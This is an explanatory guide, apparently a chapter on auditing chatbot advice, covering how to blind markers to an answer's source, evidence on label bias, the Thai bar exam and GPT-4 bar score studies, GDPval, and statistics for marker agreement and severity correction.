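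Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of ways to mark written legal answers, reports that grades in the German state law exams differ by the candidate's gender and the origin of their name, and that markers are drawn towards a grade they have already seen. These findings are reasons to hide the candidate's identity and any earlier grade from markers, although the gaps between groups could have causes other than bias. Nagl also notes that grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. Using a code number instead of a name doesn't hide these features, but markers in a large exam can rarely identify a candidate from them.

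A chatbot's style can easily reveal which product wrote an answer. A marker who reads 60 answers from each of five products may notice that one often uses tables and another always ends by offering to draw up a budget. Removing the product's name then does little to hide its identity. OpenAI says that style may have revealed the model in its GDPval test.

### Three things to hide

An auditor may want to hide from markers that an answer came from a machine, which product wrote it, and what mark another marker gave it. Knowing each of these can distort the results in a different way.

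If markers are harsher on machines, every chatbot's score falls. The chatbots' ranking may still be accurate, but comparisons with human professionals or a fixed pass mark won't be. The trainee doctors who marked Google's AI co-clinician, for example, knew when they were talking to a human doctor. In an audit that tests only chatbots, markers will assume that a machine wrote every answer. The auditor can mix in some answers by practitioners and tell the markers that both kinds are included, without saying how many there are of each.

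The ranking can change if markers know which chatbot wrote each answer. A marker may pay for one chatbot, or have read about another's mistakes. Many audits can remove the names, as the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC did in their study of assistants' news answers. Each answer should have its own random code. If every answer from one product is labelled "Chatbot C", markers will form an opinion of Chatbot C after a few answers and apply it to the rest.

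Another marker's grade is the easiest of the three to hide, because it is not part of the answer. The auditor only has to keep it off the form and out of any shared spreadsheet. Some exams let the second examiner see the first examiner's grade, which German constitutional law allows, according to Nagl. But agreement between the two examiners is then weak evidence that the grade is right.

### How much a label changes the marks

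Researchers can measure this kind of bias by showing people the same text under different labels. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 participants rated advice, some written by people and some by a language model. The researchers told 255 of them that an AI had written the advice and 245 that a human had, regardless of who wrote it.

Advice averaged 3.91 for quality with the human label and 3.60 with the AI label. The effect size, which is the gap divided by the typical spread of ratings, was 0.26, which researchers usually call small. The AI label also lowered ratings for emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08, an effect size of 0.21.

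Participants still preferred the language model's writing. They rated its texts 4.05 for quality on average, against 3.46 for the human ones. This difference of 0.59 points was about twice the effect of the label. If the two effects add together, truthful labels would reduce the language model's lead to 0.28 points.

Two other experiments found an effect in the same direction. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people to judge comments under different source labels. Its published comparisons imply that comments labelled as human scored about 0.76 points higher than those labelled as AI, both for trust and for the overall rating. Comments labelled as a mixture of human and AI work scored in between. People who used AI more were not clearly less biased. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people rated poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale when told that named poets, rather than an AI program,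 had written them.

None of these experiments asked professionals to mark answers against a guide, and a guide should leave less room for bias. A label is more likely to affect a rating for empathy than a decision about whether an answer gives the £20,000 ISA limit. In an audit, a label could also raise an AI answer's mark, if the marker assumes that the AI has looked up the figures and checks them less carefully. The experiments are a good reason to hide the source, but an auditor can't use them to work out how many points to add back if the markers already know it.

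### The Thai bar exam study

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) secretly entered eight language models in a mock bar exam alongside 42 Thai law students and legal practitioners. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council each wrote one question and its official answer before the exam, so the models could not have found them online.

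The human participants had three hours and wrote by hand without electronic aids. The researchers put each question to each model once, without web search, and told the model to write like a student answering by hand. They then copied the models' answers into the same booklet format as the human participants' answers, gave every booklet a code and shuffled the booklets. The examiners did not know that any of the answers came from machines.

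Each question was worth ten points, and the usual pass mark for three questions is 15 out of 30. The models averaged 13.12 and the people 12.04. This one-point gap could easily be chance, because there were only eight models and their totals varied widely. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, one point below the best human. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, and the other five models scored between 8 and 12. Three of the eight models and 15 of the 42 people reached the pass mark, although the count of models in the paper's text is two.

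In this first phase, each examiner marked all 50 answers to one question. Comparing models with people on a single question is fair, because the same examiner marked both. But the marks can't show whether a question was hard or its examiner was strict. The models averaged 3.00 on the first question, compared with 5.25 and 4.88 on the others. The question may have been harder for them, or its examiner (A in the paper) may have been stricter about the kind of mistake they made.

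The second phase can separate the two. The researchers took all three answers from five participants, including Claude, and had the other two examiners mark them as well. All three examiners therefore marked the same 15 answers, without seeing each other's marks. Examiner A averaged 4.67, B 6.33 and C 6.30, so A was about 1.6 points stricter than the others.

Most of that gap came from three answers to the second question, in which a company has replaced its directors but the official gazette has not yet published the change. Two of the old directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them for themselves. The seller can still demand payment from the company, because the law protects people who deal with a company in good faith. In the three disputed answers, the participants reached this conclusion without naming the section of the law that is decisive in the official answer.

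Under the Bar Council's marking rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. The rules don't cover missing section numbers. Examiner A gave the three disputed answers 1, 1 and 2, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8. On the other 12 answers, A was only about 0.7 points stricter, so a single adjustment for A's severity would have been too small for the disputed answers and too large for the rest.

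The second phase is a limited test of severity. For each question, one of the three examiners had written the question and marked all 50 answers, while the other two marked only five. Some of the differences between examiners may reflect that experience. Five participants are also too few to correct the other 135 marks from the first phase with any confidence.

The researchers then gave 26 language models the same materials as the examiners and asked them to mark the 15 answers. The table compares the three examiners with the three models the researchers studied most closely, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. It measures agreement between markers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that.

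| Answers marked | Agreement among examiners | Agreement among models |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (5 answers) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Question 2 (5 answers) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| Question 3 (5 answers) | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| All 15 answers | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| The 12 undisputed answers | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Fifteen answers give only rough estimates. With all 15 included, the 95% range is −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and 0.54 to 0.91 for the models. The researchers also did not calibrate the examiners, because they wanted to measure how much examiners disagree without preparation. Calibration would probably have exposed the gap in the rules, and the examiners could then have agreed on how to fill it. The figure of 0.36 is therefore not an upper limit on how well experts can agree.

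The models agreed with each other largely because, on the disputed answers, 22 of the 26 gave average marks close to those of examiners B and C. Only GPT-5.4 Nano's average came near A's. An auditor who used only models would have seen little sign that qualified examiners disagreed. Agreement among the three main models fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the marking rules and to 0.47 without the official answers.

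The researchers had the three main models mark the answers three more times to see how consistent each model was. Claude's marks hardly changed between runs, with an alpha of 0.998. Agreement was a little lower for Gemini (0.945) and lowest for GPT-5.4 Pro (0.877). The examiners did not mark anything twice, so the study shows how far they agreed with each other but not how consistent each examiner was.

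The study shows that an auditor can hide machine answers among human ones and get usable marks. It does not show whether the secrecy changed those marks, because no examiner marked the answers knowing which ones came from a machine. The paper also does not report whether the examiners suspected that some did.

### The claim that GPT-4 beat 90% of bar candidates

A much better-known exam result relied on markers who knew they were reading a machine's answers. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the test behind the announcement. The researchers used the Uniform Bar Examination, which is half multiple choice and half written, and gave GPT-4 297 points out of 400. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark between 260 and 270.

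Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted GPT-4's total score for the sake of argument but questioned its percentile. OpenAI's report gave no source for the percentile. A draft of the paper by Katz and colleagues had mentioned a percentile chart from a recent exam, and the percentile matches a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it in July, and they tend to score lower than people who take it in July.

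The NCBE doesn't publish percentiles, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would compare with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates in February | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois candidates in July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

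The last row is calculated from the one above it. Martínez estimates that 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, a common pass mark, so 69% pass. GPT-4 beat 62% of first-time candidates, made up of the 31% who failed and another 31% who passed. It therefore beat 31 of every 69 who passed, or 45%. These estimates are also approximate, because they assume that scores follow a bell curve and that written scores are spread in the same way as multiple-choice ones. But every row uses the same GPT-4 answers and differs only in the group of people GPT-4 is compared with.

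Martínez also criticised the marking of the written answers. The markers did not report using an official marking guide, training in bar exam marking, or going through the calibration that official markers do. They compared GPT-4's work with good answers published by Maryland's bar examiners, who don't say what mark each one received. The marking was also not blind at first.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process. Two of them, a law professor and a practising attorney, agreed on each score after debating it, and tried to be conservative. Other lawyers then checked the marking and gave marks at least as high. According to Martínez, this check was blind, but it covered only selected answers, and the two main markers produced no independent marks to compare. GPT-4 also received each question one part at a time, slightly reworded, whereas human candidates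 see the whole question at once.

When Martínez first published the criticisms, Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile, as Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reported. They called the figure conservative because they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, which they thought had harmed students' learning. Neither point answers the objection that February candidates are an unusually weak group.

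The claim that GPT-4 passed is much more secure than the claim about its rank. When Martínez ran the multiple-choice test 50 times, GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost the same as the original 75.7%. Martínez also accepts that the essay marks would have to be very wrong to turn a pass into a fail. But a smaller error, such as a written score nine points too high, would mean that GPT-4's written answers belonged below the 5th percentile of successful candidates instead of at the 15th.

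Later tests have not settled what mark GPT-4's essays deserved, because they used different models and mostly different exams. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025) reused the same multiple-choice questions, but it tested two much smaller models and no essays. Even after extra training on bar questions, the better model averaged no more than about 53%, compared with 67.5% for people.

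*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average of past top scorers on all four multiple-choice Indian law exams. But on three written papers, each marked by five people, the human answers got the higher mark in 11 of 15 comparisons and Gemini's in three. The Thai study is the strongest of these tests on written answers, because its examiners used official rules and did not know that machines were taking part. It found that the average model scored close to the average candidate. All these models now have successors, so the results are more useful as lessons in marking than as a guide to current products.

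### What blinding can remove from an answer

The Thai researchers could hide which answers came from models partly because they told the models to write like students. That made sense for a comparison with students, but a consumer audit tests what a product gives its users, and the more an answer is disguised, the less it resembles what a user would see.

| What the auditor does | What it hides | What it may change |
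|---|---|---|
| Removes names, logos and the chatbot's references to itself | The most obvious clues | Very little |
| Puts every answer in the same font, as plain text | Layout and the style of links | Headings and tables that guide or mislead the reader |
| Rewrites every answer in one style | Most habits of wording | Tone, emphasis and sometimes facts |
| Tells each chatbot to write in a set style | Many of the same habits | The advice itself, since ordinary users don't give that instruction |

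Suppose a chatbot's ISA answer opens with a large heading that promises a safe plan, and mentions only in its last line that investments can fall in value. In plain text, the warning looks as important as everything else. If someone rewrites the answer, the warning may move to the second sentence and the promise may disappear. The marker would then give the chatbot credit for a much more careful answer than the one the saver read. Rewriting can also make an answer less careful, for example by changing "this may suit you" to "this suits you".

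The auditor can avoid this by judging content and presentation separately. Specialists check a plain-text copy, with the names removed, for factual errors and missing advice. The test of whether people can use the advice should show them the answer as the product displays it. A specialist who has to judge both versions should see the plain one first. The auditor should publish the two results separately, because an accurate answer can still lead people to make a mistake.

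Rewriting answers to hide their source is a last resort, but it may be worth doing when an audit compares chatbots with human professionals and their styles obviously differ. A second person should then check every number, condition and expression of doubt against the original. At five minutes each, checking 300 answers would take 25 hours.

### Testing whether markers can tell

An auditor can check whether the blinding worked by asking markers, after they have finished marking, to guess the source of a sample of answers. Asking earlier would prompt them to look for clues. For each answer, the marker says whether a person or a machine wrote it, or which product did, and explains the guess.

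The auditor then compares the guesses with chance, which depends on the mixture of answers. In the Thai exam, 42 of the 50 participants were human, so an examiner who guessed "human" every time would have been right 84% of the time without being able to tell the difference. To avoid this problem, the auditor can work out the success rate separately for human and machine answers and average the two:

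balanced success rate = (share of human answers guessed correctly + share of machine answers guessed correctly) / 2

Someone who always guesses "human" scores 100% on the human answers and 0% on the machine answers, which averages 50%. This average is the chance level whatever the mix of human and machine answers.

With 30 human answers and 30 machine answers, random guessing would get about 30 of the 60 right, and 39 or more would be unlikely by chance. A lower total doesn't prove that the blinding worked, though. If markers could identify 60% of the answers, a test with 60 guesses would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The auditor would need about 200 guesses to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

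The same test can be used for products, with markers guessing which chatbot wrote each answer. If five chatbots supply equal numbers of answers, random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and 29 or more correct guesses out of 100 would suggest that markers recognise some of the chatbots. Such thresholds are valid only if the guesses are independent, and one marker who knows how a product tends to write can make many correct guesses. The auditor should also check the results for each marker and each product separately.

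Marks can also be biased when markers guess the source wrongly. Participants in *Beauty Is Human* who were told nothing about the poems' sources guessed correctly only 47.3% of the time. They rated the AI poems higher on average (5.30 against 4.18). They were also more likely to think a human had written a poem they liked, with each extra point in a person's rating associated with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in "human" guesses. For the same poem, people who thought a human wrote it gave it 0.89 points more than people who thought AI did.

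An auditor can make that last comparison wherever two markers scored the same answer but guessed differently about whether a person or a machine wrote it. A gap in their marks is a warning, but it doesn't show whether the guess or the mark came first. Markers may give more points to answers they believe are human, or they may decide an answer is human because they think it is good. In the poetry experiment the ratings came before the guesses, so the second explanation is at least plausible.

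Random labels can separate the two explanations. In a pilot, the auditor could warn all the markers that some labels will be false, then tell half of them that an adviser wrote a practice answer and the other half that a chatbot did. But reliably detecting an effect as small as the 0.26 in the advice experiment would take about 230 independent marks under each label, and six experts who each mark 20 practice answers produce only 120 marks in total. Most auditors will do better to use the time to hide the source.

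If the guessing test shows that markers can identify the answers, the auditor should publish the success rate and not describe the marking as blind. The clues that markers mention, such as a standard closing offer or an unusual way of showing links, may be easy to remove. The auditor can remove them from a random sample of answers and have the edited versions marked by experts who have not seen the originals. If the new marks change the order of the products, the original ranking is not safe to publish.

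## Measuring agreement and correcting for strict or lenient markers

Experts can disagree about an answer even when they don't know its source. If two experts mark each answer, an auditor can measure how much they disagree and whether some markers are stricter than others.

### Why percentage agreement flatters

The simplest measure is the percentage of answers to which both markers gave the same mark. It can be high just because most answers deserve the same mark. In this invented example, two advisers check 100 answers for serious errors:

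| | Second adviser: sound | Second adviser: serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser: sound | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| First adviser: serious error | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The advisers agree on 90 of the 100 answers. But someone who passed every answer without reading it would also agree with the first adviser on 90.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the advisers' agreement with what they would reach if each kept the same overall habits but picked answers at random. The first adviser calls 90% of answers sound and the second 92%, so both would say "sound" 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% of the time. Both would say "serious error" 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 83.6%, and:

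kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than that. The physicians who judged HealthBench answers agreed 77.5% of the time, but their kappa was only about 0.36.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much kappa depends on the mix of cases. Two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each eye was healthy enough for the dog to breed. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed nearly all of them. When the researchers altered the data so that about half the eyes passed and the vets still agreed on 53, kappa rose to 0.77.

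Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some prefer measures that avoid it. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the problem becomes noticeable once one category covers more than 60% of cases, and that Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is much less affected. For the two advisers, AC1 is 0.88 and kappa is 0.39.

An auditor looking for dangerous advice should take the lower figure seriously, because the advisers seldom agree about which answers are dangerous. A separate calculation for errors makes this clear:

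agreement on errors = 2 × errors both reported / (errors the first reported + errors the second reported) = 2 × 4 / (10 + 8) = 44%

The same calculation for sound answers gives 95%. In the dog study, the vets' agreement was 94% on eyes that passed and 22% on eyes that failed.

Kowalska and colleagues also warn that labels for kappa values, such as "fair" or "good", rest on somewhat arbitrary cut-offs. The vets' 0.18 counts as "slight" agreement on one scale and "poor" on two others. With only 60 dogs, the 95% range was also wide, from −0.02 to 0.38. An auditor should publish the table of counts so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

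The range can be too narrow if the cases are related. A dog's two eyes tend to be alike, so examining both gives less information than examining one eye from each of two dogs. Five chatbots' answers to one question are related in the same way. To allow for this, the auditor can calculate the range by repeatedly drawing questions at random, each with all its answers, instead of single answers.

### Measures for marks with several levels

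Ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 3 as just as much of a disagreement as a 5 and a 0. That is reasonable for unordered categories but not for marks out of five. Weighted kappa takes account of the size of the gap:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average disagreement observed / average disagreement expected by chance)

A gap of two marks counts twice as much as a gap of one under linear weights, and four times as much under quadratic weights, which square the gap.

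Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but works with any number of markers and allows for answers that some of them did not mark. It estimates chance disagreement by comparing all the marks in the data, regardless of who gave them. It has versions for unordered categories, ordered marks and numerical scores. In the plan for six experts and 300 answers, each of the 15 pairs of experts marks 20 answers. Alpha can measure agreement across all 300 in one calculation, whereas Cohen's kappa would need 15.

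The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers. One version measures agreement and is lowered by differences in strictness between markers, while another measures consistency and ignores those differences. The intraclass correlation is closely related to the generalisability coefficient that helps auditors decide how many questions to ask.

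The choice of measure can completely change how much two markers appear to agree. Suppose a strict marker gives five answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient marker gives the same answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They put the answers in the same order but never give the same mark.

| Measure | Result | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical marks | 0% | As a plain description, alongside another measure |
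| Marks no more than one apart | 100% | To decide which answers need a third marker |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 | Two markers and unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.44 | Two markers and ordered marks |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.80 | The same, when large gaps matter much more than small ones |
| Krippendorff's alpha, numerical version | 0.80 | Several markers, or answers that only some of them marked |
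| Intraclass correlation, agreement | 0.83 | Numerical marks that the auditor will compare with a fixed pass mark |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | Rankings, when the same people mark every chatbot |

Differences in strictness can also lower measured agreement in real marks. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of how teams choose creative ideas, four people rated every team's proposals. The strictest rater's average was 3.05 and the most lenient rater's was 5.36, so alpha was close to zero. But the correlations between their scores for the teams ranged from 0.35 to 0.55, so they ranked the teams somewhat similarly. Because all four rated everything, their differences in strictness did not favour any team.

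An exam body can also make agreement look better by changing what counts as agreement. Education Week (2019) reported a dispute over edTPA, a US assessment for new teachers. Drew Gitomer, an education researcher, objected that its version of kappa counted marks one level apart as agreement. Under this rule, on a five-point scale, a marker who gives every answer a 3 agrees 100% of the time with one who gives a mixture of 2s, 3s and 4s, even though the first marker has not distinguished between the answers.

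### How far the experts agreed in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of how well AI does professional work. It covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and at least three people reviewed each one. A typical task took a professional about seven hours and could involve spreadsheets, slides or other files.

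OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and had experts mark the work that people and AI models produced. An expert from the same occupation saw the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and explained the ranking. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Seven models each attempted every task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with a professional's work, which gave 1,980 comparisons per model.

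Claude Opus 4.1 did best: experts judged its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Newer models have replaced all seven models tested, so these results are now more useful as an example of how to run and report an evaluation.

The experts may have recognised some of the models. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content of the work. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

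To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each judgement 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts with scores H1 and H2:

agreement = 1 − |H1 − H2|

A pair of experts scored 1 if they made the same choice, 0 if they made opposite choices, and 0.5 if only one of them called it a tie. The average was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between an expert and OpenAI's automated marker.

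The paper doesn't say how much of this agreement could be luck. That depends on how often experts chose each option. Suppose they preferred the professional's work 50% of the time, called a tie 10% of the time, and preferred the model's 40% of the time. These shares are assumptions, though GPT-5's actual win rate was close to 40%. Two experts who chose at random with these shares would make opposite choices 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 40% of the time, which costs 0.40. Exactly one would call a tie 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of the time, which costs half as much, or 0.09. So:

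chance agreement = 1 − 0.40 − 0.09 = 0.51

weighted kappa = (0.708 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.40

With the same assumed shares, the automated marker's figure is 0.30. Under these assumptions, its agreement beyond chance is about a quarter lower, although its raw agreement is only slightly lower (65.7% against 70.8%).

Chance agreement is higher for weak models. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. If another 5% were ties, two experts choosing at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time, because both would usually pick the professional's work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the less capable models, and say this is because those models' work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Chance could also explain some of the extra agreement. The overall figure of 70.8% combines strong and weak models, so a proper correction needs the counts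 for each model.

Weighted kappa and the ordered version of alpha are designed for ordered scores. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and alpha are "less directly applicable" because their experts' scores are ordered, which is a fair objection to ordinary kappa but not to these versions. Their own formula already gives the observed agreement in a linearly weighted kappa, so they only had to estimate chance agreement and subtract it. Alpha would also have handled three experts per attempt.

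OpenAI also asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They judged GPT-5's work better in 23% of these ratings and bad or catastrophic in about 29%. Most often, they found it acceptable but weaker. These ratings show how serious the losses were, but they can't be used to correct GPT-5's win rate because the experts didn't review its wins, some of which they might also have judged differently.

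Overall results can still be useful when experts agree only moderately, because one expert's odd choices tend to cancel out another's over many comparisons. But a preference that most experts share, such as for attractive slides, doesn't cancel out. Scores also depend on how ties are counted. Epoch AI points out that the public GDPval leaderboard reports both a win rate and a figure for wins plus ties. A model that won 40% of its comparisons and tied 10% would score 40% on the first measure and 50% on the second.

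### Agreement in licensing exams

Professional exams report agreement in different ways. NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) counts marks within its tolerance as agreeing. The Massachusetts teacher licensing tests (MTEL) also report identical marks separately. *Low Inter-rater Reliability of a High Stakes Assessment of Teacher Candidates* (2021) gives a weighted kappa for trained evaluators who marked 19 candidates in a Californian teaching assessment.

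| Exam or evaluation | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NextGen trial, January 2026: drafting a document | Marks within the tolerance | 97% |
| NextGen trial: advising a client | Marks within the tolerance | 78% |
| NextGen trial: performance tasks | Marks within the tolerance | 77% |
| Massachusetts teacher test, one written question | Marks no more than one apart | 98.7% |
| The same question | Identical marks | 67.4% |
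| Californian teaching assessment | Weighted kappa | 0.17 |
| GDPval | Same preference, with half credit if only one expert called a tie | 70.8% |

On the Massachusetts question, nearly a third of the answers got two marks that were one point apart. MTEL also gives a reliability of 0.80 for the two marks combined. By the standard formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.67 between the two markers.

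The Californian result suggests that trained evaluators can still agree very little. Their weighted kappa ranged from −0.29 to 0.54 and never reached the 0.70 that the researchers took as the standard. The estimates are rough, though, because there were only 19 candidates.

A licensing decision also depends on many answers, so the total can be more reliable than any one mark. In the January 2026 trial, NCBE estimated the reliability of the whole NextGen exam at 0.87, but nearly half of that exam's score comes from machine-marked multiple-choice questions. A sector audit made up entirely of open-ended answers has no such questions, so it needs either better agreement between markers or more questions.

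### Estimating how strict each marker is

An auditor can't tell from a low average alone whether a marker is strict or has read worse answers. PACES, the clinical exam for future hospital specialists, allows a better comparison because two examiners watch the same candidate with the same patient. If one examiner regularly gives lower marks than the other, the candidates can't be the reason.

*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) used these pairs to compare 1,259 examiners. If examiner A works with B, and B later works with C, the marks show how strict A is compared with C, even if A and C never examine together. The paper estimated all these differences together using many-facet Rasch measurement, which extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch.

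The method separates the things that affect a mark. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, set out the equation, which for an audit would be:

log(probability of mark k / probability of the mark below k) = answer quality − marker severity − criterion difficulty − step threshold

The step threshold allows some steps on the marking scale to be harder than others. For example, going from 4 to 5 may take a much bigger improvement than going from 2 to 3. The left side is the log-odds of the higher mark, and all four terms on the right are in the same units. An increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

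Suppose that markers can only pass or fail an answer, so there is one step. The answer has a quality of 1.3, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5 and the step has a threshold of 0.3. Subtracting the difficulty and the threshold from the quality leaves 0.5, and subtracting the marker's severity from that gives the log-odds of a pass. For a lenient marker with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is a probability of 73%. For a strict marker with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds are 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is a probability of 50%.

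### How a correction can reverse a ranking

Now suppose an auditor doesn't know how strict these two markers are, and has both mark the same 100 answers, which are of similar quality. The strict marker passes 50% and the lenient one 73%. The log-odds of a pass are 0 and about 1, so the gap in severity is about 1.

The strict marker then marks all of chatbot X's answers in the main test, and the lenient marker marks all of chatbot Y's answers to the same questions. Y appears to win by ten points. To correct for severity, the auditor adds 0.5 to X's log-odds and subtracts 0.5 from Y's:

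| Chatbot | Marker | Answers passed | Log-odds | Corrected log-odds | Expected passes with an average marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Strict | 60% | 0.41 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Y | Lenient | 70% | 0.85 | 0.35 | 59% |

After the correction, X leads by 12 points. The calculation is simplified because it treats all of a chatbot's answers as equally good. Specialist software estimates the quality of each answer, the severity of each marker and the other terms together.

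The reversal also depends on how well the auditor has measured the gap in severity. The chatbots change places only if the gap exceeds about 0.44. With 100 shared answers, the gap's 95% range is roughly 0.4 to 1.6, which still includes gaps small enough to leave Y ahead. With 20 shared answers, the range is roughly −0.3 to 2.3, so the auditor couldn't be sure which marker was stricter. The chatbots' pass rates are uncertain too.

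An auditor can test a correction by shuffling the markers' names and repeating it. If the shuffled corrections change the ranking as much as the real one does, the auditor has little reason to trust the new order. Sunkavalli ran this kind of check on a ranking of language models used as markers. The real correction moved several neighbouring models by one place, but the shuffled corrections produced larger changes.

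### Linking the markers

The method works only if shared answers connect all the markers, directly or through other markers. McManus and colleagues give the example of two exam centres with four examiners each. If no examiner works with anyone from the other centre, nobody can tell whether one centre has stricter examiners or weaker candidates. A single examiner who works at both centres creates a link, though a weak one.

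Even a large exam can lack these links. Three sittings of PACES were enough to connect all the examiners, but when the researchers analysed only two consecutive sittings, the examiners split into 19 unconnected groups.

If lawyers mark the legal answers and doctors mark the medical ones, the two groups have no answers in common, which limits what an audit of several fields can claim. The auditor can still compare chatbots within each field, but a lower average for law could mean either worse answers or stricter lawyers. Asking the doctors to mark some legal answers would link the two sets of marks, but the doctors' marks would be a poor guide to legal quality.

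The plan for six experts already links them all, and a strict pair of markers lowers all five chatbots' scores on a question, so the auditor has little need to correct the ranking for strict or lenient markers. Correction is more useful when markers have to divide the chatbots among themselves or when some markers drop out partway through.

### What corrections do in real exams

In PACES, McManus and colleagues attributed 87% of the systematic variation in marks to candidates, 12% to examiners and 1% to stations. These shares leave out unexplained variation, so they cannot be compared with the PLAB 2 figures. Correcting for examiners' severity would have changed the result for 4.1% of the 10,145 candidates: 2.6% would have passed instead of failing, and 1.5% would have failed instead of passing.

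The effect was small partly because each candidate met ten examiners, as *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* explains. It can be much larger in other exams. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a 2008 study of a communication skills exam in which differences in examiners' strictness accounted for 44% of the variation in scores, while students' ability accounted for about 10%.

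Some boards adjust every candidate's score for how strict the examiners were and how hard the cases were. ABOG, the American Board of Obstetrics and Gynecology, has done this since 2021, and its candidates wait about six weeks for their results while it analyses the marks. The anaesthesiology board also uses this method, according to *The American Board of Anesthesiology's Standardized Oral Examination for Initial Board Certification* (2019). For AI, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the same method so that one system doesn't outrank another just because its marker was more lenient.

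McManus and colleagues suggest that exam bodies could instead pair strict examiners with lenient ones and use the original marks. An auditor could do the same after calibration, and this would be easier to explain to a company that complains about its score. But estimating severity takes a lot of marking. In PACES, an examiner's estimate had a standard error of 0.19 after 50 candidates and 0.13 after 100, while the spread between examiners was only 0.33. Among examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, the correlation between estimates from earlier and later sittings was about 0.6, which the researchers considered acceptably high. Among those who had seen fewer than 40, it was only 0.13, because estimates from so few candidates are unstable. An auditor therefore shouldn't reuse estimates from a small audit.

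### When one number for severity is not enough

The standard model gives each marker a single severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that this may be unrealistic if a marker treats some answers differently or if their severity changes during the work. The Thai bar examiner who was much stricter about missing section numbers is one example. The equation can include an extra term for a marker who is strict on a particular criterion, but estimating many such terms would take far more marks than most audits have.

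Software can also show when a marker's scores don't fit the model. Measurement Research Associates' *The Measurement of Examiner Consistency* recommends a statistic that divides the variation in an examiner's marks by the variation the model expects. A result near 1 is normal. A much higher one means the marks are erratic, for example because the examiner gives low marks to answers everyone else thinks are good. A much lower one means they are unusually predictable, perhaps because the examiner gives nearly everything the same mark. Adjusting for the examiner's average severity would fix neither problem. The auditor should look at the marks and, if necessary, have someone else re-mark those answers.

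### High agreement about a wrong answer

None of these measures can detect a mistake that all the markers make, such as relying on an outdated ISA rule. If the marking guide contains an error, training can even increase agreement on it, because all the markers learn to apply it.

Rasch measurement doesn't correct for leniency shared by the whole panel, because it measures each marker's severity only relative to the other markers. A corrected mark is the mark an average member of that panel would give, so if the whole panel is too lenient about drug doses, the corrected marks will be too high.

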